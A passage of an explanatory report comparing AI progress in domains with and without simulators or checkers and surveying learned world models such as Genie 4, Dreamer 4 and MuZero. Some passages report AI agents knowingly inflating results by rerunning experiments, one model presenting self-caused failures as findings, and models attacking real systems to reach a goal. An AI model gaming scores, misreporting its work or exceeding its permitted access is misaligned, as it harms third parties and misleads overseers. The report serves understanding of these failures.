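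None of these accounts describes a tree search like AlphaZero's, and OpenAI said the unit distance result didn't come from a system built to search through proof strategies. The companies haven't published their methods in full, so tree search may have been used in training or for other proofs. A reasoning model also searches in a looser sense when it tries an approach, drops it when it seems to be failing and starts another, relying on its own estimate of where each approach will lead. Lean could in principle have guided these proofs step by step, as it does in AlphaProof, but in most of these accounts it appears only as a checker.

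Lean checks only whether a proof establishes its theorem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. The algorithm still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), because the hypothesis concerns running time as inputs grow without limit. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data, which outside experts are now helping to make understandable.

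OpenAI also published the prompt behind another of its proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model "to actually put in the effort" needed. This fits the earlier finding by Everitt and colleagues that language models often don't use their full abilities on a task. AlphaZero needs no such encouragement, which suggests that a model can reach superhuman results in mathematics without pursuing them as single-mindedly as AlphaZero pursues a win.

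### Work without a fast checker

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work where feedback is slower or less clear. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a method for training language models that would do as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time but no internet access.

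On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for this and excluded gains that came from rerunning experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably read the human paper in training did better but still didn't match the human result, so the idea was hard to implement as well as to come up with.

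This task did have a score, but each measurement took a lot of compute and was noisy. If a training run took 50 GPU-hours, an agent could do only 60 of them, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million practice games. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from random variation. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both agents noted in their transcripts that this would inflate their results, and did it anyway.

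*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar gap from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the scientists who had led them rejected the results. It argues that earlier tests of AI research mostly covered narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

Professional work may have no score until somebody looks at the result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as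 a finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the best result rose by 17 points within weeks, so the lack of a fast checker seems to slow progress on this kind of work without stopping it.

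### How much of the difference comes from the simulator?

The domains differ in several ways at once:

| Domain | Exact simulator of each step | Checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, shogi and Go | Yes | Yes | Far beyond human level with tree search |
| Olympiad problems in Lean (AlphaProof) | Yes | Yes | Silver-medal level with tree search |
| Written reasoning (DeepSeek) | Yes, but it shows little about progress | Yes | Tree search failed, plain reinforcement learning worked |
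| AlphaEvolve's problems | No | Yes, with a score | New mathematical records |
| Research mathematics in 2026 | Lean, apparently used mostly as a checker | Yes | Proofs of famous open problems |
| Inventing a training method (Epoch) | No | Slow and noisy | 15% of the human gain |
| Epoch's own work | No | No, people grade it | 65% to 82% of the employee standard |

AI is much stronger in the domains at the top of the table than in those at the bottom, which is the broad pattern the missing-simulator view predicts. But strong results correlate more closely with having a checker than with having a simulator. AlphaEvolve set records without simulating its steps, and DeepSeek's tree search failed despite having an exact simulator.

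It is uncertain even how much the checker contributes, because a domain with a checker also has a clear goal, and usually has plenty of practice material and allows attempts that take few resources. Mathematics is also unusually self-contained, because everything needed to prove a theorem follows from definitions that the prover can look up. A checker also doesn't determine how good a model will be. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on Epoch's index of abilities, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields, so the difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models.

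A better experiment would give the same model the same theorems and vary only when it can consult Lean: after every tactic, only after a complete proof, or only once a day. Comparing the first two conditions would show what step-by-step simulation adds to a checker, and the third would show how much performance depends on fast feedback. The closest existing evidence is that AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 2,000 points lower without search. This shows that lookahead can matter a great deal, but only in a game where an exact simulator and a good value function were both available.

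The barrier argument is strongest in a modified form, in which agents in the real world lack reliable feedback that is easy to get, and a simulator is one way to provide it. An accurate simulator of training runs would have allowed a vast number of attempts within Epoch's 3,000 GPU-hours. A perfect simulator of Epoch's office would also supply the missing checker, because it would include the colleagues who grade the charts. A simulator that modeled those colleagues inaccurately would not help with the charts, even if it modeled the physical office accurately.

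### Whether any of these systems pursued a goal outside mathematics

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without doing this. Williams recalls Bostrom's scenario in the account of Alpöge's proof.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. AlphaProof could not have behaved like Bostrom's AI, because its only actions are tactics in Lean and nothing in a proof state represents the computer it runs on. A general-purpose model that can use the internet has more options. None of the accounts of the 2026 proofs mentions a model trying to get more computers or to influence anyone, but they are about theorems and may not cover everything the models did. The AISI incident from the previous section is a more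 direct test. The models there also had a goal that a program can check, which was to find a protected piece of data. Some of them attacked real people's systems to reach it, even though they had no exact simulator of the internet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams, by contrast, considers the possibility that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Epoch's experiment gives this some support, since a new training method can definitely be tested and the agents still did badly. But the agents used older models,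 GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and each test took hours of computing, whereas Lean can reject a bad step almost at once.

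## How faithful the learned world models of 2024 to 2026 are

An agent that looks ahead in a domain without an exact simulator needs a learned world model. How much the model helps depends on what it predicts, how long its predictions stay accurate, and whether they hold for actions absent from its training data. Companies that build these models publish a fair amount about how long their generated worlds stay consistent, but much less about whether the predictions are accurate.

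### Three designs

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) surveys 200 papers on world models and describes three main designs, which differ in what they predict. Suppose a robot is about to push a cup toward the edge of a table and needs to predict what will happen.

A *latent dynamics* model compresses the robot's camera image into an array of numbers and predicts how the array will change. It usually also predicts a reward, such as −1 if the cup is likely to break, but a person can't see a broken cup in the array. MuZero and the Dreamer models work in much this way. The Dreamer models' arrays have a random part as well as a deterministic one, so they can represent a push that may or may not tip the cup over. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

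A *video generation* model predicts what the camera will show, so the robot gets pictures of a falling cup. People can check these by eye, but another program has to work out from them whether the cup broke and how bad that is. The pictures can be very convincing. GameNGen imitates the shooting game Doom at about 20 frames a second, and people could tell its images from real ones only 58% to 60% of the time.

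A *joint-embedding predictive* model, the type LeCun favours, predicts abstract features of a scene, which might capture roughly where a cup is but leave out the reflections on it. A robot can compare the predicted features with those of a picture of its goal, but people can't read the features. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then control a robot arm without any data from that arm. It took about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates video, so both are too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

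### From Sora to Genie 4

| System | Announced | What the user controls | How long the world stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | February 2024 | A description before the video starts | Videos last up to a minute |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | A starting image, then keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute, but 10 to 20 seconds in most examples |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | A description, then movement and changes by text | A few minutes, with visual memory of about one minute |
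| Genie 4 | October 2026 | The same, with live control of sound and camera | Up to two minutes |

*Video generation models as world simulators* introduced Sora, an OpenAI model that generates video from a written description. OpenAI admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that a person in a video might bite a biscuit without leaving a mark. Sora also didn't accept actions while a video ran, so an agent couldn't use it to compare two moves.

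Interactive video world models accept actions, but the early ones had very little memory. Willison's *Genie 2* (2024) describes Oasis, a generated copy of Minecraft in which looking straight up at the sky replaced the player's surroundings with a new world.

Google DeepMind's Genie 2 partly fixed this. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) explain in *Genie 2* that it predicts each compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's latest action. It could redraw places that had gone out of view, and it could start several times from the same frame and show what followed from different actions, which is what lookahead needs. But Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 often went wrong well before its one-minute limit. In one of DeepMind's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. Genie 2 could run in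 real time only at lower quality.

Genie 3 ran in real time at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that generating a world frame by frame is usually harder than generating a whole video at once, because errors accumulate. If each frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting error, only about 6% of two-minute sessions, at 2,880 frames each, would avoid one. In Genie 3, a typed instruction could change the weather or add a character, but the agent itself could do little more than move around.

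Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the current version in *Genie 4* on October 27, 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. It opened to eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

Reports differ on how long Genie 4's worlds last. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, writes that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But DeepMind had already described Genie 3 as consistent for a few minutes, and according to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the new model supports "a few minutes" of interaction. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), explains most of the difference by saying that the doubling is relative to the trial version of Genie 3, which Google had capped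 at 60 seconds. Most likely, a Genie 4 session can run for a few minutes, with a consistent scene for up to about two. Two minutes is twice as long as the public trial of Genie 3 allowed, but not clearly longer than Genie 3 stayed consistent in DeepMind's own demonstrations.

Genie 4 also uses a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to direct events. Gemini breaks the user's request into steps, monitors the scene and revises the steps if the user intervenes. 凤凰网 gives the example of a kitchen stove fire, which should produce smoke, then set off sprinklers, then make people react.

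This makes a scene more coherent, but it could mislead a planner. A director that works toward the requested event may show it even if the agent's action would not have caused it. In one of DeepMind's robotics experiments, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. A video of the robot completing those steps is therefore weak evidence that the plan would work on a real robot.

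Google DeepMind lists other faults. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. Complex interactions between several independent agents remain an open problem, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes faults that viewers noticed in the launch videos. A castle tower changes from square to round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt said he had none. These are casual observations, but there is little better evidence because Google published no physics benchmark that others could repeat.

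### Pictures and states

In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, classifies world models by what they output. A *renderer* outputs observations, usually pictures. A *simulator* outputs the state, which includes every object's position, speed and properties. A *planner* outputs actions. By this standard, the rules of chess written as code are a simulator, while Genie 3 is a renderer. The buildings in a drone shot generated by a renderer may look flawless from above but look wrong if somebody tries to drive through the streets below.

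World Labs has a commercial reason to call simulation the most important of the three, because its product, Marble, generates solid shapes that a physics engine can use. But the distinction between simulation and rendering matters for planning. An ordinary game engine records that a door is locked, so the door stays locked after the player walks away. A renderer has to generate the door again when the player returns, and the picture may not show whether it is locked.

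Wang and colleagues state the difference mathematically. They write a world model as

T: S × A → Π(S),

which means that it takes a state from S and an action from A and returns probabilities for the next state. A rigorous simulator is

T: S × A → Π(S × F),

where F is feedback that other programs can read. It includes the agent's own position, sensor readings, rewards and facts about the other objects. The simulation must also be physically consistent, free of drift and reproducible, and it must respond to the agent as it acts. Wang and colleagues break this standard into eight capabilities and count how many of the 200 papers make each one a main contribution.

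| Capability | What a traditional simulator provides | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Asset construction | Objects and places that users can edit one by one | 19% |
| Physics engine | Motion calculated from physical laws | 17% |
| Interaction | Any agent can act on any element at any time | 40% |
| Controllability | Precise settings for the scene and how it develops | 62.5% |
| Stability | The same inputs produce the same results | 40% |
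| State feedback | Positions, rewards, sensor data and physical quantities | 22.5% |
| Diversity | Controlled variation between scenes | 23% |
| Evaluation metrics | Established measures and correct labels for testing | 25.5% |

These percentages measure how much attention researchers give each topic, not how well the systems perform. A large share for controllability could mean that the work is going well, or that the problem is still hard enough to need a lot of it.

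Of the 163 papers that present a working method, only 6 describe a system that allows queries about object states or physical parameters while the model runs. Only 45 explicitly report sensor outputs beyond colour images. Wang and colleagues count unclear cases separately from clear absences, so a few more systems may allow such queries. They exclude Genie 2 and Genie 3 from their statistics because DeepMind released them without formal papers.

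MuZero shows that a model can be useful for planning even if nobody can query its state. But MuZero plans for one scoring rule, whereas an agent that receives a new goal every day has to tell from each prediction whether the goal has been met. If the goal is to leave the building secure, a realistic picture of a closed door isn't enough, because the door may be unlocked.

Wang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether these models give the same result when run twice. Suppose a planner tries two actions once each in a world model and scores them 6 and 5. If repeating an action can shift its score by 2 points in either direction, the 1-point difference is almost no evidence that the first action is better. The planner could average over many runs, but video models already take several minutes per action.

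Some newer systems combine a physics engine with a generator. OrbiSim calculates positions and velocities in an explicit physics module and uses a neural network only to draw the result. This keeps the state readable, but someone has to supply equations that suit the domain. Other systems train a video model to produce output consistent with 3D geometry. This raised a real robot's success rate from 61% to 81% in one such system, GEM-4D, so errors that barely affect how a video looks can greatly affect how well a robot performs.

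### Laws or surface patterns

A model that has learned the laws of motion should predict motion correctly in situations unlike its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to known laws. They trained models of several sizes on up to 3 million videos. The models predicted motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within their training range. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed them.

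One experiment suggests why. Every ball in the training videos moved fast, some to the right and some to the left. When the researchers showed the model the first few frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn around. The model may have been copying the most similar training video, since nothing in the laws of motion would make the ball reverse. In another experiment, the model trained only on red balls and blue squares. When it had to continue a video of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, apparently because it gave more weight to colour than to shape.

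The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from different sets of objects and tested the models on sets that weren't in the training data. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the models had trained on 6 kinds of scene, but only 10% when they had trained on 60. This is encouraging for models trained on a large share of the world's video, since many new situations are combinations of old ones, but less so for planning actions that nobody has filmed.

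Realistic images are also weak evidence of correct physics. Motamed and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, filmed 66 physical scenarios, such as objects falling or liquids mixing, and asked video models to continue them. A score of 100% meant that a model's video matched the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same event matched each other. The best model scored 29.5%. Sora scored only 10%, though its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. Sora was at a slight disadvantage because it started from a single frame, while the best model saw several seconds of video, but other models that started from one frame scored up to about twice as high as Sora.

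Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned the law either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, this should have been easy, because the law gives the force directly:

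F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Instead the network predicted forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions, they got a strange expression unlike Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. When a network trained on Othello moves reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost the rest. As with value equivalence, such a model can be good enough until the task changes, as it did when they asked about forces instead of positions.

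Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that this failure depends on the training method. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into bins, and they added noise to its inputs so it would learn to handle its own errors. With a long history of positions, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. It learned to represent the gravitational force when limited to the most recent positions.

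A short history helps because the next position is approximately

x(next) = 2 · x(now) − x(previous) + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet was at 10.0 on one axis and is now at 9.8. Without a force, it would next move to 9.6. If it moves to 9.5 instead, gravity accounts for the 0.1 difference. A network given only the latest positions has too little information to fit the whole ellipse, so it has to compute the effect of gravity.

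So a general-purpose network can learn a law of motion, but accurate prediction alone doesn't ensure that it will. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for, so they could choose a suitable history length. Nobody knows the equivalent choice for a supply chain. These experiments used small models and simple physics, and none of them tested Genie 4. Newer benchmarks are closer to practical use. Wang and colleagues list What-If World, which intervenes on a cause and examines the effect, and RoboWM-Bench, which tests whether generated robot motions work when executed.

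### Websites, software and text

Most of today's AI agents work on computers, so they need to predict what a command or a click will do rather than how a cup will fall. Video models like Genie 4 are poorly suited to this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the user's description includes it, but an agent that files invoices needs to predict what the next page will say.

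For much of this work, agents already have an exact simulator, because they can run the software. A programming agent can try its code in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, and restore the copy if something breaks. A learned model is mainly useful when a program takes a long time to run or when its effects would be hard to undo.

Meta's Code World Model (2025) learned from records of how variables change as each line of a Python program runs. It predicts the output of short functions correctly about 94% of the time. That is impressive for a model that doesn't run the code, but running a short function takes a fraction of a second and always gives the right answer.

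Language models can also predict what happens in a world described in words. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Ruoyao Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and an action, and asked for the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 got all of it right at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, about 0.6%. GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, than changes that followed without further action, such as a cup under the tap filling.

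GPT-4 is old now, and models trained for this task do much better. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained small language models on records of such environments. The models predicted the next state almost perfectly in two closed worlds, one of household tasks and one of school science. They were less accurate in a simulated online shop, where a search can return products the model cannot know about.

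Real websites have the same problem on a larger scale. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae et al., 2024) tested whether language models could pick which of two pages would follow an action on a web page. People chose correctly 83% of the time, while the models averaged about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. *WebWorld* (2026) trained models on over a million interactions with the open web so that they could simulate sessions of more than 30 steps. But a long, plausible session isn't necessarily accurate. If an agent clicks "Confirm order", a model may correctly predict that a confirmation page will appear if the item is in stock, but whether it is in stock depends on the shop's database.

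NeuralOS (Rivard et al., 2025) predicts each frame of a Linux desktop from mouse and keyboard inputs. It placed the cursor within about two pixels of the correct position. But on a test of 73 kinds of larger change, such as a window opening, it produced the right kind only 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common kind would have scored 1.4%, so NeuralOS had learned a lot about the desktop, but not enough for an agent to rely on it for several steps.

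### People, institutions and hidden states

Before signing a year's contract with a new supplier, the purchasing agent would have to predict whether the supplier's machines will keep working and whether its managers will honour the price. It would also need to know whether a new tariff is likely and whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy.

The video models cover the physical part best, but only for minutes at a time. Other world models could look further ahead. One that predicted a month per step could cover a year in 12 steps, and LeCun's design includes levels of abstraction partly to allow such long-range predictions. A language model can already describe a supplier's next year in a paragraph, but none of the accuracy tests above covers predictions like that, and checking one would take a year.

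Genie 4 generates characters who walk, talk and react to events. DeepMind presents them as natural, but a character can behave naturally without doing what a particular person would do. DeepMind also lists interactions between several agents as an open problem, and a negotiation involves at least two agents. A language model may better predict the supplier's reply to an offer, since it was trained on a great many negotiations.

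None of these video or screen models represents an institution as something with its own state, such as a company's debts or a court's backlog. Language models learn general patterns about institutions from their training text, such as that companies in financial trouble often delay payments, but these patterns aren't enough to determine whether a particular supplier is in trouble.

Researchers have made some progress on physical things that are out of sight. Wang and colleagues describe LiveWorld, which is designed to keep events outside the camera's view synchronized with the rest of the scene. They also report that UWM-JEPA, a joint-embedding model, scored 0.77 accuracy on a five-step prediction task with some objects hidden, compared with 0.53 for a similar model without its special representation of uncertainty. But while a hidden object usually leaves evidence of where it went, a supplier's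 debts may leave no trace in anything the agent can see until the deliveries stop. A better world model could estimate the risk from payment records and news reports, but sharper frames or longer sessions wouldn't provide that information.

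## What planning gains from an imperfect model

A learned model can be wrong in places and still help an agent choose better actions. How much it helps depends on how far ahead the agent plans, how much it searches and whether it can recover from mistakes. Theoretical results put bounds on the harm that a model's errors can do, and experiments with games, robots and language-model agents show what planners have gained from learned models.

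### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits the error in an imperfect model's estimate of a policy's value. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and R, and a model predicts every reward correctly but gets the probabilities of the next state slightly wrong. Its error ε is the *total variation* distance between its probabilities and the real ones, which is the largest difference between the two for any event. If ε is 0.01, the model might put the chance of a breakdown at 2% when it is really 3%, but not when it is 4%.

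An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If the reward per step is at most R, no policy can be worth more than R/(1 − γ).

Let V(s) be a policy's true value from state s, and V̂(s) its value according to the model. Both include the same immediate reward, so they differ only in what comes next:

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ · [model's average of V̂(s′) − real average of V(s′)]

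Adding and subtracting the real average of V̂(s′) splits the difference into two parts:

γ · [model's average of V̂(s′) − real average of V̂(s′)] + γ · [real average of V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The first part is the harm done by one wrong prediction. Since V̂ is never more than R/(1 − γ), misplacing a share ε of the probability changes its average by at most εR/(1 − γ). The second part is the original difference again, one step later. If D is the largest difference at any state, then

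D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.9, while the policy's value could be as high as 10. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the planning horizon ten times as long and the bound 110 times as large. The bound is then 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost uninformative.

This is a worst case, and real errors are often much less harmful. Suppose a contract earns the purchasing agent 1 a week while the supplier stays in business, and the model omits a 1% chance each week that the supplier closes. At γ = 0.99, the contract is worth 100 according to the model. Its true value is about 50 if a closure ends the earnings for good, but about 99 if the agent can find a new supplier and lose only a week's earnings. The omission therefore causes a large error in the contract's value only if the loss is permanent.

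The lemma also concerns the error in a policy's value, but a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. If the model overestimates the value of every contract by the same amount, the planner still picks the best one.

### Choosing how far to look

An agent with an inaccurate model may do better by planning less far ahead than its goal requires. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed this for models estimated from limited data. With a short horizon, the agent ignores some real rewards, but errors accumulate over fewer steps and fewer policies can look best by chance.

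The simulation lemma gives a rough version of the trade-off. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the horizon the agent plans with, and H the number of steps that really matter. The loss from planning is at most

R · (H − h) + 2εR · (h² − h).

The first term covers the rewards the agent ignores. The second is twice the lemma's bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the plan the agent chooses and too low for the best one. If H is 100, the sum is smallest at a horizon of 5 or 6 steps when ε is 0.05, and at about 25 steps when ε is 0.01. Planning the full 100 steps becomes best once ε falls to about 0.0025.

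The bound is still very loose. At 25 steps it allows a loss of 87 out of 100, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size. But it supports part of the missing-simulator view, because a more accurate model makes planning further ahead worthwhile. It also suggests that long plans need very accurate models, since halving the error only about doubles the best horizon.

### Plans that work only in the model

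The lemma judges one fixed policy, but a planner compares many and picks the one with the highest score, which makes model exploitation possible.

Suppose a planner compares equally good plans using a model whose scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overrate the top-scoring of 10 plans by about 1.5 points and the top-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2, so the overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

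Planning with an imperfect model can also produce better plans. If the true quality of the 1,000 plans varies as much as the errors do, the chosen plan will be about 2.3 points better than average. A perfect model would find one 3.2 points better, so the imperfect model provides most of the benefit. This result assumes that errors are usually modest. If a model occasionally gives a terrible plan an enormous score, a thorough search is likely to find that plan.

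David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned model, or "dream", of a level from the game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the agent scores by staying alive. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the dream monsters from firing. It scored 2,086 in the least random version of the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly less than an agent acting at random.

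Ha and Schmidhuber then made the dream more random, which produced a better agent because the model's mistakes were harder to rely on. The agent scored 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the real game.

### What search added in MuZero

Two studies examined what MuZero's learned model contributed. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards its model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned.

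MuZero's predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that had produced the training data. The errors were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later, so searching the early models more deeply would have been a poor way to discover those policies.

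He and colleagues next tested search without the policy network, which normally determines which actions the search tries first. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value network with random rollouts. Search in the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much worse than the same search in an exact simulator. When they restored the policy network, planning beat the network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The policy network steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, so MuZero can get strong results even though its model is poor elsewhere.

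Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much search helps at each stage. They used eight tasks, including small-board Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
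| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To calculate what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still did reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban. In another comparison, search after training added 7.4 percentage points. Giving the trained agents much larger searches than usual lowered their median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the model built up.

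Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the exact simulator after training. The median gain was only about 2 points, though a much larger one would be expected if the model's errors had been the main limit. Scores in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but there the simulator also included hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Even with the exact simulator, performance collapsed when the search tried all actions evenly instead of following the policy network. The value function had learned little about the situations that unusual actions led to, so its estimates there were often wrong. As with DeepSeek's tree search, perfect prediction helped little without a reliable way to judge the results.

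The small gains may partly reflect the tasks, since a well-trained network can do many of them without looking ahead. Search after training did matter a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright. AlphaGo Zero was likewise much weaker without search. The tasks were also small and closed, and none of the agents was a language model with broad knowledge to guide its search.

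### Practice in a learned world

MuZero practised in the real game and used its learned model to plan its moves. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 practises inside its learned model, then acts in the real game without planning. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested it on finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) had reported that an earlier Dreamer learned to find diamonds through 100 million steps of play in the real game. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game during training.

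It learned in three stages. First, a network learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The network then learned to imitate the players on 20 labelled tasks and to recognize when a task had succeeded. Finally, the agent practised inside the network's predictions, starting each rollout from a moment in a recording, and reinforcement learning favoured the actions that led to predicted success. Hafner and colleagues call this last stage "imagination training".

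The agent then played 1,000 hour-long test games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the learned model helped most with the items that took longest to reach.

Dreamer 4's horizon is much shorter than its task. Its world model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. Its discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, and a value function estimates rewards beyond the end of each rollout. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sequence of smaller tasks so that it could pursue a goal that takes 20 minutes.

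They also took precautions against model exploitation. They trained the world model's predictions on an ordinary sample of recordings, because recordings chosen for their successes would have taught it to predict success too often. During practice, they penalized the policy for moving too far from its imitation of human players.

Dreamer 4 is good evidence that a learned model can give an agent some of the practice AlphaZero had, even though the agent rarely found a diamond. The method may also extend to the huge amount of video that doesn't record anyone's actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the players' actions, the model kept most of its accuracy at predicting the effects of actions. But all the videos came from one game with fixed rules, and the agent chose its actions without lookahead.

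*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent, built on Gemini, that follows instructions in many games using a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from human play, then from reinforcement learning in the games. DeepMind then put it into photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way to requested places although it had trained only in games and research environments. DeepMind demonstrated this without measuring a success rate.

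DeepMind has used Genie 3 to test SIMA 2 and train it further, but SIMA 2 does not use Genie to compare actions before taking them. SIMA 2's results also show how much practice can matter. Two Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay knew a great deal about the world but succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks. SIMA 2, which was trained on gameplay, came close to human performance in its training games.

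### Lookahead with a learned model

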